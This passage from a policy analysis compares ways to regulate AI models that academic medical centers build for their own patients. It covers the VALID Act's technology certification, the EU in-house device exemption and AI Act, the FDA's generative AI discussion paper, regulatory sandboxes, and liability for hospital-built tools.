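The safeguards, which the bill calls mitigating measures, include warnings, staff training and confirmatory tests. They can also include how closely the laboratory works with the treating doctor. A hospital's test could therefore be placed in a lower tier than an identical test from a distant company. This resembles Gottlieb's idea, except that the hospital would have to show that its closeness to patients reduces a particular test's risk.

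The bill's main novelty was technology certification, under which the FDA would approve a developer's methods once for a group of moderate-risk tests that use the same technology, such as mass spectrometry. The developer would submit its procedures for designing and validating tests, along with full data on one representative test. After approval, the developer could add tests to the group without a separate review of each. High-risk tests were ineligible. A new kind of moderate-risk test could qualify if the developer gave the FDA 60 days' notice and the agency didn't object.

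Tests that certified laboratories offered when the bill became law, or began offering within 45 days afterwards, would have been exempt from premarket review and from the rules on quality and labeling, as long as the laboratory didn't change them significantly. The FDA could still have demanded evidence if it had credible information that a test was invalid, falsely advertised or likely to cause serious harm. The laboratory would then have had 45 days to respond, and a test that failed could have lost its exemption.

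The bill came closest to passing in 2022, when senators put it in a package renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA. Negotiators left it out of the final version, according to the Colorado BioScience Association's *CBSA Strongly Urges Congress to Enact Legislation to Modernize Diagnostic Testing*, and it was also left out of that year's big spending bill. Academic medical centers and the Association for Molecular Pathology had lobbied against it, arguing that it would burden hospital laboratories and that reform should be made through CLIA. The 2023 version expired when that Congress ended.

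When the bill stalled, the FDA pursued its own rule. In March 2023 the lawyer James Boiani warned in Axios (2023) that this would expose the agency to lawsuits, and it did. The episode supports Gottlieb's preference for a statute over FDA policy. But it also suggests he may struggle to get one, since academic medical centers helped defeat the last compromise and would be subject to the statute he proposes.

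### Technology certification for a family of hospital models

The VALID Act would have covered little hospital AI. It included some software that interprets laboratory tests, but not software that analyzes signals, patterns or images from devices, so an alarm that tracks readings from a bedside monitor would still have been regulated as a device. Congress could, however, create the same kind of certification for clinical AI.

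An academic center builds several models the same way, training decision trees on its own records to estimate inpatients' risk of various complications. It applies for one certification. Its written procedures define each complication and require a silent run on 20,000 hospital stays. To pass, a model must catch at least 60% of cases, and at least 20% of its alerts must be correct.

The center chooses its kidney injury model as the representative. In the silent run, 800 patients develop kidney injury. The model catches 520 of them (65%) and raises 1,700 false alerts, so 23% of its 2,220 alerts are correct. The model passes, and the FDA certifies the method.

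Next the center builds a model for serious bleeding, which affects 200 of the 20,000 patients. The model catches 130 of them, again 65%, but raises 1,300 false alerts, so only 9% of its alerts are true. The center's own procedures don't allow it to use this model. But the FDA doesn't see the result before launch, so the center has to enforce its own pass mark against a model it has paid for and wants to use. Inspectors might discover a violation later. The FDA could then block the center from adding models or, if the center didn't fix the problem, withdraw the certification.

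The six-hour sepsis alarm is harder to classify. A missed case could delay lifesaving treatment, which suggests the alarm is high-risk and therefore ineligible for certification. The center could reply that nurses still check patients as they did before, so the alarm isn't the only protection. If the FDA accepted this, the alarm would be moderate-risk and eligible. But this argument holds only if nurses don't become less vigilant because they trust the alarm, a form of automation bias that worried the FDA in 2022.

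Certification would handle updates well because the center could retrain a model by the approved procedure without asking again. It would need permission to change the procedure significantly, for example by shortening the silent run, and would probably need a new certification to replace decision trees with a language model.

The representative test is the weak point. Tests that run on the same kind of laboratory instrument share many sources of error, so success with one is decent evidence about the others, but models that share a method can differ much more because their performance depends heavily on what they predict and how the developer defines it. Epic's accuracy figures, for example, held up much better for some of its models than for others. Congress could address this by extending the 60-day notice to every new model and requiring the center to include its silent-run results in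 the notice. That would still be much less work than a full review of each model.

### How far the comparison holds

Laboratory tests can also become less accurate over time, but laboratories have good ways to notice. They regularly run control samples with known values and compare their results with other laboratories' through proficiency testing. Stanford similarly tests its chart-reading automations against sets of expert-checked answers. A model that predicts sepsis has no such control sample, because the outcome is known only later and treatment may have changed it.

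The VALID Act's exemption for existing tests is a bad one to copy for AI models. A laboratory test that nobody has altered since 2022 is probably about as good as it was then, but an AI model may have become much less accurate even if nobody has altered it. An exemption for existing models would need to expire unless the hospital retested them.

Models also spread more easily than tests. A hospital that wants to run another laboratory's test needs the equipment, the chemicals and people who know how to use them. Copying a model's files costs almost nothing, although connecting the model to the hospital's records takes work. The VALID Act would have let an existing test keep its exemption at other certified laboratories under the same owner. This was a modest concession for tests, but applied to a model it could cover dozens of hospitals in a large system, some with very different patients.

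Laboratory tests and hospital AI models differ less in how they affect treatment than they seem to. A doctor usually orders a test to answer a question, whereas a model's sepsis alarm interrupts a nurse who may not have been thinking about sepsis. But some tests practically decide the treatment, such as those that determine which breast cancer patients get drugs aimed at the HER2 protein. The comparison suggests that Congress should sort hospital models by what happens when they are wrong, as the VALID Act proposed for tests.

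The history of laboratory tests also shows a loophole in the phrase "developed and used in academic medical centers". A laboratory-developed test has to stay in one laboratory, but that laboratory can accept specimens from elsewhere, so a company can test patients across the country without selling a kit. An academic center could similarly keep an AI model on its own servers and charge other hospitals to score their patients' records. To close the loophole, Congress would have to limit the lighter rules to models that a center uses on its own patients.

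## The European Union's exemption for devices made in hospitals

The EU already has a middle category much like the one Gottlieb wants. A European hospital can build a medical device, including an AI model, and use it on its own patients without the outside review a company would need. The product is still legally a device, and the hospital must meet conditions that took effect in May 2021. The conditions tightened the rules for hospitals, because the EU's earlier device law did not regulate in-house development, according to *Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software*.

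A device must normally comply with the Medical Device Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), before it can be used in the EU. The maker declares that it complies by putting a CE mark on it. For devices above the lowest risk class, the maker usually first needs an assessment from a notified body, an independent organization that a national government has designated for this work. Article 5(5) lets hospitals skip both steps. The main official explanation is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), which representatives of all the member states endorsed. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

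### A tumor-outlining tool under Article 5(5)

Suppose a university hospital treats children with brain tumors. Before radiotherapy, a specialist outlines the tumor on a scan so that the team can aim the beam. The hospital trains a model on its old scans to draft the outline, which a doctor then corrects. An outline that is too small leaves some of the tumor untreated, and one that is too large exposes healthy brain to radiation. If a company sold this tool, a notified body would have to assess it, because software that informs treatment decisions is normally in at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes.

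To qualify for the exemption in Article 5(5), a hospital has to make the tool and use it within the same institution. It can start from someone else's software, since modifying a device to create a new one counts as making it. Article 5(5) also applies if the hospital buys a CE-marked tool for adults and uses it on children. But an app that patients use at home doesn't qualify, which would rule out a tool like Hartford HealthCare's PatientGPT.

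The hospital must not transfer the tool to another legal entity. Several hospitals can be one legal entity if a single organization runs them, even in different cities. A single hospital can also contain several legal entities, in which case it may not be able to transfer the tool between them. Doctors can use the tool remotely as long as they don't make it available to another entity.

Hospitals can still share a written procedure for making a device, because the procedure isn't itself a device. A second hospital could follow it to train a tool on its own scans. For AI this may be better than copying the model, because the new tool is fitted to the second hospital's patients, although the hospital needs enough of them. Hospitals can also share results. A laboratory may test specimens from elsewhere and send back its findings, so a hospital could perhaps run its tool on another hospital's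 scans and return the outlines. This resembles the loophole in US laboratory law. The EU narrows it by requiring anyone who sells diagnosis or treatment remotely to EU patients to use devices that comply with the regulation, and American hospitals can't claim the exemption.

The exemption also excludes devices made on an industrial scale, a term the regulation doesn't define. The Medical Device Coordination Group suggests looking at volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, and says a hospital shouldn't make more devices than it needs. That limit makes sense for leg braces, but it hardly restricts software, because one copy can serve every patient in the hospital.

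The tool has to meet the same general safety and performance requirements as a commercial one, and the hospital has to keep weighing the tool's benefits against its risks, including user error. The hospital also needs an "appropriate" quality management system, which means written procedures for assigning responsibility, managing risk, tracking the device and dealing with faults. The regulation doesn't define "appropriate". Companies often follow the international standard ISO 13485, but certification is optional for hospitals, according to Team-NB, an association of notified bodies.

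The hospital must publish a declaration that identifies the tool and its purpose, states that it meets the safety requirements, and justifies any that the tool doesn't fully meet. The official template has a column for the tool's risk class but none for its accuracy, so a child's parents could learn from it that the tool exists but not how often its outlines are wrong.

The hospital puts performance data in technical documentation, which must be detailed enough for the national authority to check that the tool meets the requirements. The hospital generally has to provide this documentation only if the authority asks. Once the tool is in routine use, the authority can also ask about its results and any complaints or corrections.

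Finally, the hospital has to review its experience with the tool and correct any faults. If the outlines got worse after the hospital bought a new scanner, it could retrain the model without anyone's permission, as long as it evaluated and documented the change. A company might need a new assessment for the same update. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork often lead companies to sell AI models that don't change after launch.

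| | Company selling the tool | Hospital using its own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance requirements | Apply | Apply, but the hospital can publicly justify exceptions |
| Quality management system | Required, and a notified body checks it | Required, but nobody has to check it in advance |
| Notified body assessment and CE mark | Required | Waived |
| Technical documentation | Required, and a notified body can review it | Required, and the national authority can ask for it |
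| Reports of serious incidents to the authority | Required | Depends on national law |
| Reason why no equivalent product will do | Not required | Required |

### The equivalent product test

Hospitals and their critics argue most directly about the condition in the table's last row. It requires the hospital to justify in its documentation why an equivalent product on the market can't meet its patients' needs, or can't meet them well enough. To decide whether a product is equivalent, the hospital compares it with its own device on design, performance, and the disease, patients and users each is for.

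A hospital could make a good case for exempting the children's tool if the commercial products are only for adults. The Medical Device Coordination Group gives a similar example, in which a hospital treats children but the CE-marked devices are for adults, whose hormone levels can differ. A hospital would have a harder time justifying its own tool for prostate tumors in adult men if a CE-marked one existed. A device made purely for financial reasons doesn't qualify. This rule would affect some American centers, which build their own tools partly because commercial ones are expensive.

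A hospital has to search the market for an equivalent product before it builds a device, and keep searching afterwards. A product that appears later doesn't invalidate the original justification, but the hospital should start switching to it if it meets the patients' needs at least as well. Only the market in the hospital's own country counts, so the same tool could qualify for the exemption in one member state but not in another.

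The exemption doesn't require a hospital to try a commercial product on its own patients, so the hospital may never find out whether the device it builds is better. For example, *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) lists BIAlert Sepsis, which predicts sepsis risk from health records every 30 minutes, among the AI devices approved for intensive care. A European hospital that could buy BIAlert would need a reason to build its own alarm instead. The best reason would be that BIAlert does badly on its patients, and the accuracy of another product, the Epic Sepsis Model, did vary a lot between hospitals. But the hospital can do its market search using only databases, conferences and manufacturers' information.

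The test may also be too easy to pass. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues point out that a developer can make software different from its competitors by adding or changing a feature. One of them works for Philips, which sells medical devices and might prefer tighter limits on hospitals, but their objection is a good one. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical societies, wants to drop the condition for software, arguing that one hospital's software can be very useful to patients in others. That is true of good software, but without the condition a hospital would have no duty to consider a product that outsiders have already assessed.

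### Experience so far

It is hard to tell how well the exemption has worked. Hospitals don't have to register their in-house devices in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, and they publish their declarations separately, so there is no EU-wide count of hospital-built AI models or their failures.

Hospitals use the exemption, or could use it, for serious clinical software. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* presents three AI systems developed in a German hospital setting, and ways to test them in trials. *The European Medical Device Regulation* gives the example of a program that calculates radiotherapy doses. These examples show how much the exemption can cover, but they aren't evidence that it keeps patients safe.

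How much work the exemption creates for hospitals is also uncertain. BioMed Alliance says that the sister regulation on diagnostic tests, which has a similar exemption, placed a high administrative burden on laboratories and discouraged them from developing new tests. Software teams have an added difficulty, because ISO 13485 was originally a standard for physical devices. Much of the paperwork is probably about the same whether a tool serves 50 patients a year or 50,000. If so, the burden per patient is heaviest for rare diseases, where a commercial product is least likely to exist.

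Countries also apply the exemption differently. They can restrict particular types of in-house device, and they define "legal entity" differently. Ireland's regulator, the HPRA, has a process for hospitals to notify it of in-house devices. Norway applies the EU's device rules without being a member, and its medicines agency, Legemiddelverket, has its own guide with a section on possible national provisions. Because incident reporting also depends on national law, the authority in one country might learn of a faulty model when the authority in a neighboring country does not.

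### Hospital-built models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements for high-risk AI, including rules on data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A hospital isn't exempt just because it never sells its model, since the Act also covers developers who put a system into service for their own use. But it's debatable whether a hospital-built model counts as high-risk.

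Under Article 6(1) of the Act, AI that is a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require a third-party conformity assessment. For commercial products, this usually means Class IIa or higher. A hospital can argue that Article 5(5) of the device rules removes this requirement, and that its tumor-outlining tool therefore isn't high-risk, even though an identical commercial tool would be.

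The opposing argument is that legislators used outside assessment as a sign of danger, and a tool is no less dangerous because a hospital built it. The exemption would then change the procedure for a Class IIa device but not its class. The official declaration template lends this some support because it asks hospitals for the device's risk class. But the hospital's reading fits the wording of the Act better. If that reading is right, a hospital-built model avoids both assessment by a notified body and most of the AI Act.

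Emergency care may be an exception, because the Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, whether or not they need a device assessment. A hospital-built alarm that determined which emergency patients a doctor saw first could therefore be high-risk on either reading.

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for medical devices until August 2028. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, limit the Act's requirements where other laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the details for medical devices. It would need to treat hospital-built models with care, because they are exempt from many of the device rules that are supposed to provide that protection.

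### The proposed revision

In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 5(5) as part of a wider reform of the device rules. A hospital could pass an in-house device on to another hospital or laboratory if it could show that this would serve public health or patients' health or safety, or if a public health emergency called for it. If an equivalent commercial product appeared, hospitals could keep using their own devices for another ten years. For diagnostic tests, the Commission would drop the equivalence condition.

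Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues think these changes would make it easier for hospitals to build and share tools, but they see three problems with applying them to software. First, any medical device is supposed to benefit patients' health, so allowing transfers on that ground would exclude almost nothing. Second, ten years is a long time for an AI model to stay in use without a notified body's oversight. Epic replaced its first sepsis model after four years. Third, a company could supply software for hospitals to use under their own quality systems, and so reach patients without ever getting its own assessment.

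Transfers would come with some safeguards. LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine, has published the proposed wording for diagnostic tests. It would require both institutions to keep the device traceable and the receiving institution to report incidents to the one that transferred it. The reporting duty relies on the transferring institution, which has the most to lose from bad news about the device. Neither duty would show in advance whether an AI model works on the new hospital's patients.

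A draft report for the European Parliament's public health committee would have loosened the rules further. It proposed applying the safety requirements in proportion to the device and abolishing the public declaration, which is often the only way patients can learn that a hospital built its own device. The committee voted on December 3, 2026, to keep most of the Commission's proposal and add some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

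The reform could also change how the AI Act treats medical devices. The Commission had proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to them directly. Legislators chose a different approach in the Digital Omnibus, but they could still return to the idea. BioMed Alliance wants to keep the requirements, even though it favors lighter rules for in-house devices. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. The group represents German testing organizations, which would lose business if there were fewer checks.

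The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to adopt the reform. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028. Until then, the existing conditions apply.

### What a US statute could copy

Congress could easily copy the EU's public declaration, technical documentation and duty to correct faults. A center like Duke already keeps a registry of its algorithms and collects much of the evidence, so the extra cost should be modest there, though probably not at a hospital starting from nothing. Congress should also require the declaration to state how many cases the model misses and how many false alerts it raises among the hospital's own patients, which the EU does not require.

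The equivalence condition is worth copying only in a stronger form. Under the European version, Duke would have to explain why it still needs Sepsis Watch when the FDA has authorized Prenosis's sepsis test. Duke could fairly answer that the Prenosis test is for patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, whereas Sepsis Watch screens everyone in the emergency department. But most developers could find some difference like this. Where the products overlap, Congress could require a center to run both silently on the same patients and publish the results. The company would have to cooperate, and small centers might need help paying for the comparison.

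The ban on transfers fits American hospitals badly. In many academic medical centers, a university employs the researchers, a separate corporation runs the hospital, and a third organization employs the doctors. Transferring a model from the medical school to the hospital could therefore break the rule, even before the hospital used it on patients.

The ban would also treat similar health systems very differently. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals is one corporation with about 40 hospitals, so it could use the same model in all of them. Massachusetts General Hospital and Brigham and Women's Hospital have traditionally been separate corporations, so they couldn't share one, even though they are in the same city and belong to the same system. A better rule would let a model move within a system if one named body is responsible for it everywhere and tests it at each site before use. Very small hospitals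 have too few cases to test a model on their own, so they would have to pool their results.

Enforcement would be harder to copy. Since nobody has to assess an in-house device before a European hospital uses it, the main outside check is a national authority that can request documents and inspect the hospital. Congress would have to give that job to the FDA, which has lost many staff, or to another body such as the organizations that accredit hospitals. Congress could also require centers to submit their documentation when they launch a model, rather than on request, so the regulator would at least know which models exist.

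## The FDA's generative AI paper and regulatory sandboxes

Congress has other ways to resolve the current uncertainty besides a statute for academic centers. It could wait for the FDA, which is working on an approach to generative AI, the technology that produces text and images. Or it could set up regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a government relaxes some rules for a limited time and collects evidence. It could also combine either option with Gottlieb's plan.

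On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19 (docket FDA-2026-N-7874). The agency stressed that the paper is neither guidance nor a change in policy. The FDA has little experience to build on because, as of September, it had not authorized any device with generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

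Developers have usually tested medical software by running it on a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA doubts this will work for generative AI, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large.

### How the FDA would sort tools by risk

The FDA would look at how independently a tool acts and at how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence:

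1. Non-directive: the tool gives information, such as a patient's risk of future heart trouble.
2. Action-directing: it tells someone to do something specific, such as go to an emergency room.
3. Action-taking under supervision: it acts, but a health professional oversees it.
4. Fully autonomous: it acts without a professional overseeing it.

The possible harm ranges from limited to severe. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA gives the example of two equally autonomous tools. One prescribes antibiotics for strep throat, and the other starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a mistake could cause fatal bleeding.

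Stanford's ChatEHR is hard to classify. When a doctor asks it to summarize a chart, it is non-directive, though a summary that leaves out a drug allergy could still cause severe harm. If a doctor asked what to prescribe and the tool answered, it would be directing action. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA sees a continuum between informing and directing, and that a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on.

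The answers from PatientGPT, the tool Hartford HealthCare built with K Health, vary just as much in risk. Explaining a normal cholesterol result is non-directive and carries little risk. A warning about a drug interaction could lead a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, which could be dangerous. The FDA is considering whether tools for patients are riskier in general, since patients may be less able to tell when an answer is wrong.

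The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby whose members include device makers and health systems, opposes that presumption. It wants the FDA to consider how an output actually leads to a clinical action and whether a qualified person reviews it first. That test is reasonable, but PatientGPT's drug warnings would still look risky under it because the patient may read them before any clinician does.

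The Chamber supports the two axes but complains that companies and FDA reviewers have no consistent way to place a tool on them. It agrees with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, but it also wants positive criteria and worked examples. It warns that if a small difference in wording leads to a much heavier burden, companies will design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. Developers of sepsis models have asked the FDA about adjusting their prediction windows in almost exactly this way.

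Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA didn't explain which generative AI tools are medical devices. The FDA also didn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Hospitals most need to know which tools count as devices, since their main argument is that the FDA's rules don't apply to them.

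The paper is also limited to generative AI, so it doesn't cover Sepsis Watch, COMPOSER or most other hospital-built models with published results, which predict outcomes. The axes would still suit these models fairly well. They would separate a six-hour sepsis alarm, which directs a nurse to act and where a patient could die if it is wrong, from a three-month risk score that only informs a doctor.

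### Testing software like a clinician

The FDA drew its idea for "competency-based" premarket review from how medicine evaluates clinicians, who study, pass exams, practice under supervision and face periodic reassessment. Others had suggested this before. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) describes a viewpoint in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that proposed licensing AI somewhat as states license clinicians. Patel and Blumenthal also want supervised practice for generative AI.

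The review would have two parts. In benchmarking, a developer runs the tool through standard tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, communication and safe behavior. In clinical confirmation, the developer checks how the tool performs with real patients' information or in realistic use. The options include running it on old records, having clinicians grade its answers, having it talk to people trained to play patients, and "shadow deployment", which Duke calls silent evaluation. The FDA doesn't think every tool needs a prospective clinical study. It is also considering letting qualified outsiders run some of the tests, which would help with a hospital's conflict of interest in testing its own model.

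Lenz, who advises device companies, thinks the two parts are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and isn't sure that new names will help. She also criticizes the FDA for not explaining how a developer should set a pass mark when a tool can give many different answers. Choosing a sample size is also difficult. If a chart tool left a drug allergy out of one summary in 200, staff would have to check about 600 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing even one omission. Stanford checked ChatEHR on a large enough sample for that, but didn't count omissions.

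Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has the authority to do this. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports worries about the agency's power over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and about confusion between regulators. Because states license doctors and the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, some of the agency's outside advisers questioned at an earlier meeting whether it should get involved with generative AI at all, RAPS reported. The FDA wrote that the paper doesn't address whether it would need new legal powers. Lenz thinks the premarket ideas fit existing processes but some of the monitoring ideas may need a new law.

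The doubts about testing seem weak. The FDA has long reviewed products that do part of a doctor's job, such as software that interprets heart tracings, and calling the test an assessment of competency doesn't change the agency's authority. But the comparison with clinicians could hurt the agency in court. Judge Jordan struck down the laboratory rule partly because he saw a laboratory test as a professional service, not a product. If the FDA describes an AI tool as something like a practitioner, a hospital could cite that description against the agency. The question is hardest for tools that prescribe by themselves, because states decide who may prescribe.

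The Chamber has a different objection to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, humanlike ability. It would prefer that developers show which specific tasks a tool performs reliably and where it fails.

The comparison with clinicians also leaves out that a doctor needs permission from each hospital to practice there, in addition to a state license. For a doctor, the license is the bigger hurdle, because skill mostly carries over from one hospital to the next. The Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals, so for AI the local check matters at least as much as a general license. Congress could have the FDA or an outside laboratory run the general benchmarks and have academic centers do the clinical confirmation on their own patients. That would fit Gottlieb's plan better than leaving all the testing to one or the other.

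### Hospitals as developers

According to Arnold & Porter's account of the paper, health care institutions, clinicians and professional societies might share the work of monitoring. Neither that account nor Covington's mentions separate treatment for hospitals that build their own tools.

One of the FDA's ideas would affect those hospitals anyway. The agency would evaluate the final product as users see it, not the general-purpose "foundation model" underneath. So if ChatEHR were a device, Stanford would most likely have to prove it safe, even though companies make the models it runs on.

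The FDA suggests that a company could voluntarily file confidential information about its foundation model with the agency. A device developer could then refer to the file with the company's permission. The developer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The file would save a hospital some work, but only if the company chose to submit it.

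The FDA also asks how developers should detect updates to a foundation model, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. A hospital smaller than Stanford might be unable to retest its tools after each update or negotiate a contract that guarantees advance notice.

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a tool goes into use in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarking and regular clinician review of sampled outputs. Of the paper's ideas, this one could help academic centers most. They see what happens to their patients and can switch a tool off the same day, so they could offer better monitoring than most companies. However, Lenz says the FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

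It is also unclear who would monitor the tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that academic centers do a lot to scrutinize AI tools internally, but that many questions remain about who should make sure the tools keep working. She thinks vendors should do this but says that, in her experience, they don't always. A tool built by a hospital may have no vendor to hold responsible.

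None of this will happen soon, and if Congress waits for the FDA, it may wait several years. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case. In October 2026, US and UK officials were still discussing how to develop suitable frameworks, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

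### Who answers for a hospital's own model

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, which few people would object to. The main disagreement is over the provider groups' demand that the FDA hold technology companies responsible.

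When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices in real use, hospitals and medical groups replied that manufacturers should be responsible for monitoring, MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association responded with its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written for nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other organizations. The association suggested that manufacturers submit detailed monitoring plans, with extra controls where appropriate, to simplify clearance while keeping devices safe, according to 24x7.

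This position is sensible when a hospital buys a tool, because the company knows how it built the tool and a small hospital can't find that out. But by the same reasoning, Duke, which built Sepsis Watch, should have to prove that it works.

An injured patient's legal options also depend on who built the tool. Suppose a sepsis alarm fails to go off and the patient dies. If a company sold the alarm, the family could try to sue the company over a defective product, the hospital for choosing or running it carelessly, and the doctor for malpractice. The claim against the company is uncertain because courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, but its big advantage is that the family may not have to prove anyone was careless.

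If the hospital built the alarm, the family probably loses that advantage. Courts usually treat hospitals as providing a service, not selling products, so the family would normally have to prove negligence. They would need to know how the hospital tested the alarm and what it learned from monitoring. Many states keep the records of hospital quality committees out of court so that staff can discuss mistakes openly, and a hospital might argue that its AI committee qualifies for this protection. Many academic centers also belong to state universities, and states often limit what patients can recover from public institutions.

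A patient could therefore have a weaker claim over a hospital-built alarm than over an identical commercial one. A law that made only companies liable for clinical AI would widen this gap. If Congress gives academic centers lighter rules before they launch a model, it has a good reason to make it easier for patients to bring claims against them, for example by requiring a center to disclose its test results to a patient who sues.

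The AMA's liability brief, which Vaidya reported on November 2, 2026, separates the duties of doctors, developers and health care organizations. One reason is to keep doctors from being the last barrier between a faulty model and a patient when they don't control much of the model's development and use. The AMA represents doctors, so this argument is expected, but it is reasonable in the case of a nurse or doctor who gets a score and has no way to check it.

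Suppose the alarm missed the patient because the data team had defined sepsis badly. The hospital had also skipped the silent run, and the doctor overlooked an obvious fever. With a commercial alarm, a court might divide the damages among the company, the hospital and the doctor. If an academic center built the alarm, it may well pay for all three failures. The AMA's division of blame would still help the doctor, because a malpractice payment made on a doctor's behalf is recorded in a federal database that hospitals check before granting privileges. The division would do less to discipline the institution, which pays the same total however a court divides the blame.

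### University of California Health's sandbox

In February 2026, University of California Health, which runs six academic health centers, proposed a different approach in a letter to the US health department, *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who exposed the faults of the Epic Sepsis Model, co-signed the letter as chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health.

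Hospitals and companies could propose a new "model of care", meaning a way of treating patients with AI and not just a piece of software. After an evaluation, the department would register the model of care and approve it for a limited time. Applicants would have to show that they can manage data, supervise the care and involve patients.

UC Health wants each trial to have defined safety measures, a plan for collecting evidence from real care, and public reporting of outcomes and harm. Someone would have to be clearly responsible for the patients' care, and the organization would monitor whether the tool is fair to different groups of patients. UC Health also says a sandbox must preserve existing patient protections, which can conflict with a sandbox's purpose of relaxing rules.

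In its letter, UC Health identifies only one specific rule it wants relaxed. Under anti-discrimination regulations, a qualified human translator must check a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. UC Health argues that this makes little sense for short, non-urgent text messages between patients and clinics. Because of the rule, messages may be sent late, in English, or not at all. In a sandbox, AI could translate such messages while the clinic audits a sample and passes difficult ones to a human.

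This is a good candidate for a sandbox. A clinic sends many messages, so a trial there would collect evidence quickly, and bilingual staff can check whether a translation is right. The health department wrote the rule, so it could change the rule without Congress. The trial would still need to cover less common languages separately, since UC Health's claim that AI translates short messages accurately applies only to some languages.

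UC Health is vaguer about how a trial would end, proposing no maximum length and no rate of harm at which a trial must stop. It describes sandboxes as a bridge until a more mature framework exists, but if Congress never passes one, a hospital with a successful trial would have to switch the tool off or keep asking for extensions. A sandbox therefore works better alongside a permanent law than in place of one. Gottlieb's statute could be that law, with sandbox trials supplying the evidence for bringing a tool under its rules.

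### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah already has a sandbox. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax state rules while a company tests a product. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, a telehealth company, use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The program excludes painkillers and ADHD drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that the AI can renew without a doctor's prior approval, which is close to full autonomy on the FDA's scale.

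UC Health cites the pilot as a model and says the pilot's "rigorous evaluation plan" will directly address critics' doubts about the safety of AI refills. It wrote this within two months of the announcement and gave no results, so its claim is based only on the plan.

The doctors' initial review is too small to rule out dangerous renewals. Even if the doctors found none among the first 250 in a class, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A good evaluation would also need to compare the pilot with ordinary refills, because busy clinics make mistakes too, and patients can come to harm if they run out of a drug while waiting for a doctor. It would need to compare prices as well, since UC Health expects the pilot to make refills cheaper.

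A state sandbox would do little for a hospital-built sepsis alarm, because a state like Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe but can't waive federal device law. The FDA's TEMPO pilot comes closer. It lets companies collect data from real use without first getting premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. UC Health also points to ADVOCATE, a federal research program that is testing AI agents for patients with heart failure in coordination with the FDA. UC Health says many health systems want to run similar tests for other conditions but have no regular way to apply. Opening a pilot like TEMPO to academic centers would be a modest step that the FDA could probably take without a new law.

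### Whether evidence or law is the bigger problem

Brian Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies that develops standards for medical AI. In an interview with Hughes (2026), published on December 2 as *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, he argued that the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, rather than policy. His coalition promotes testing standards, so it benefits if people agree with him.

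The hospital-built models give him a lot of support, since there is still little evidence that Sepsis Watch or ChatEHR helps patients. Duke and Stanford could have gathered more under existing law. Device rules didn't stop either from using its tool, and doctors wouldn't have learned from lighter rules whether the tool helped.

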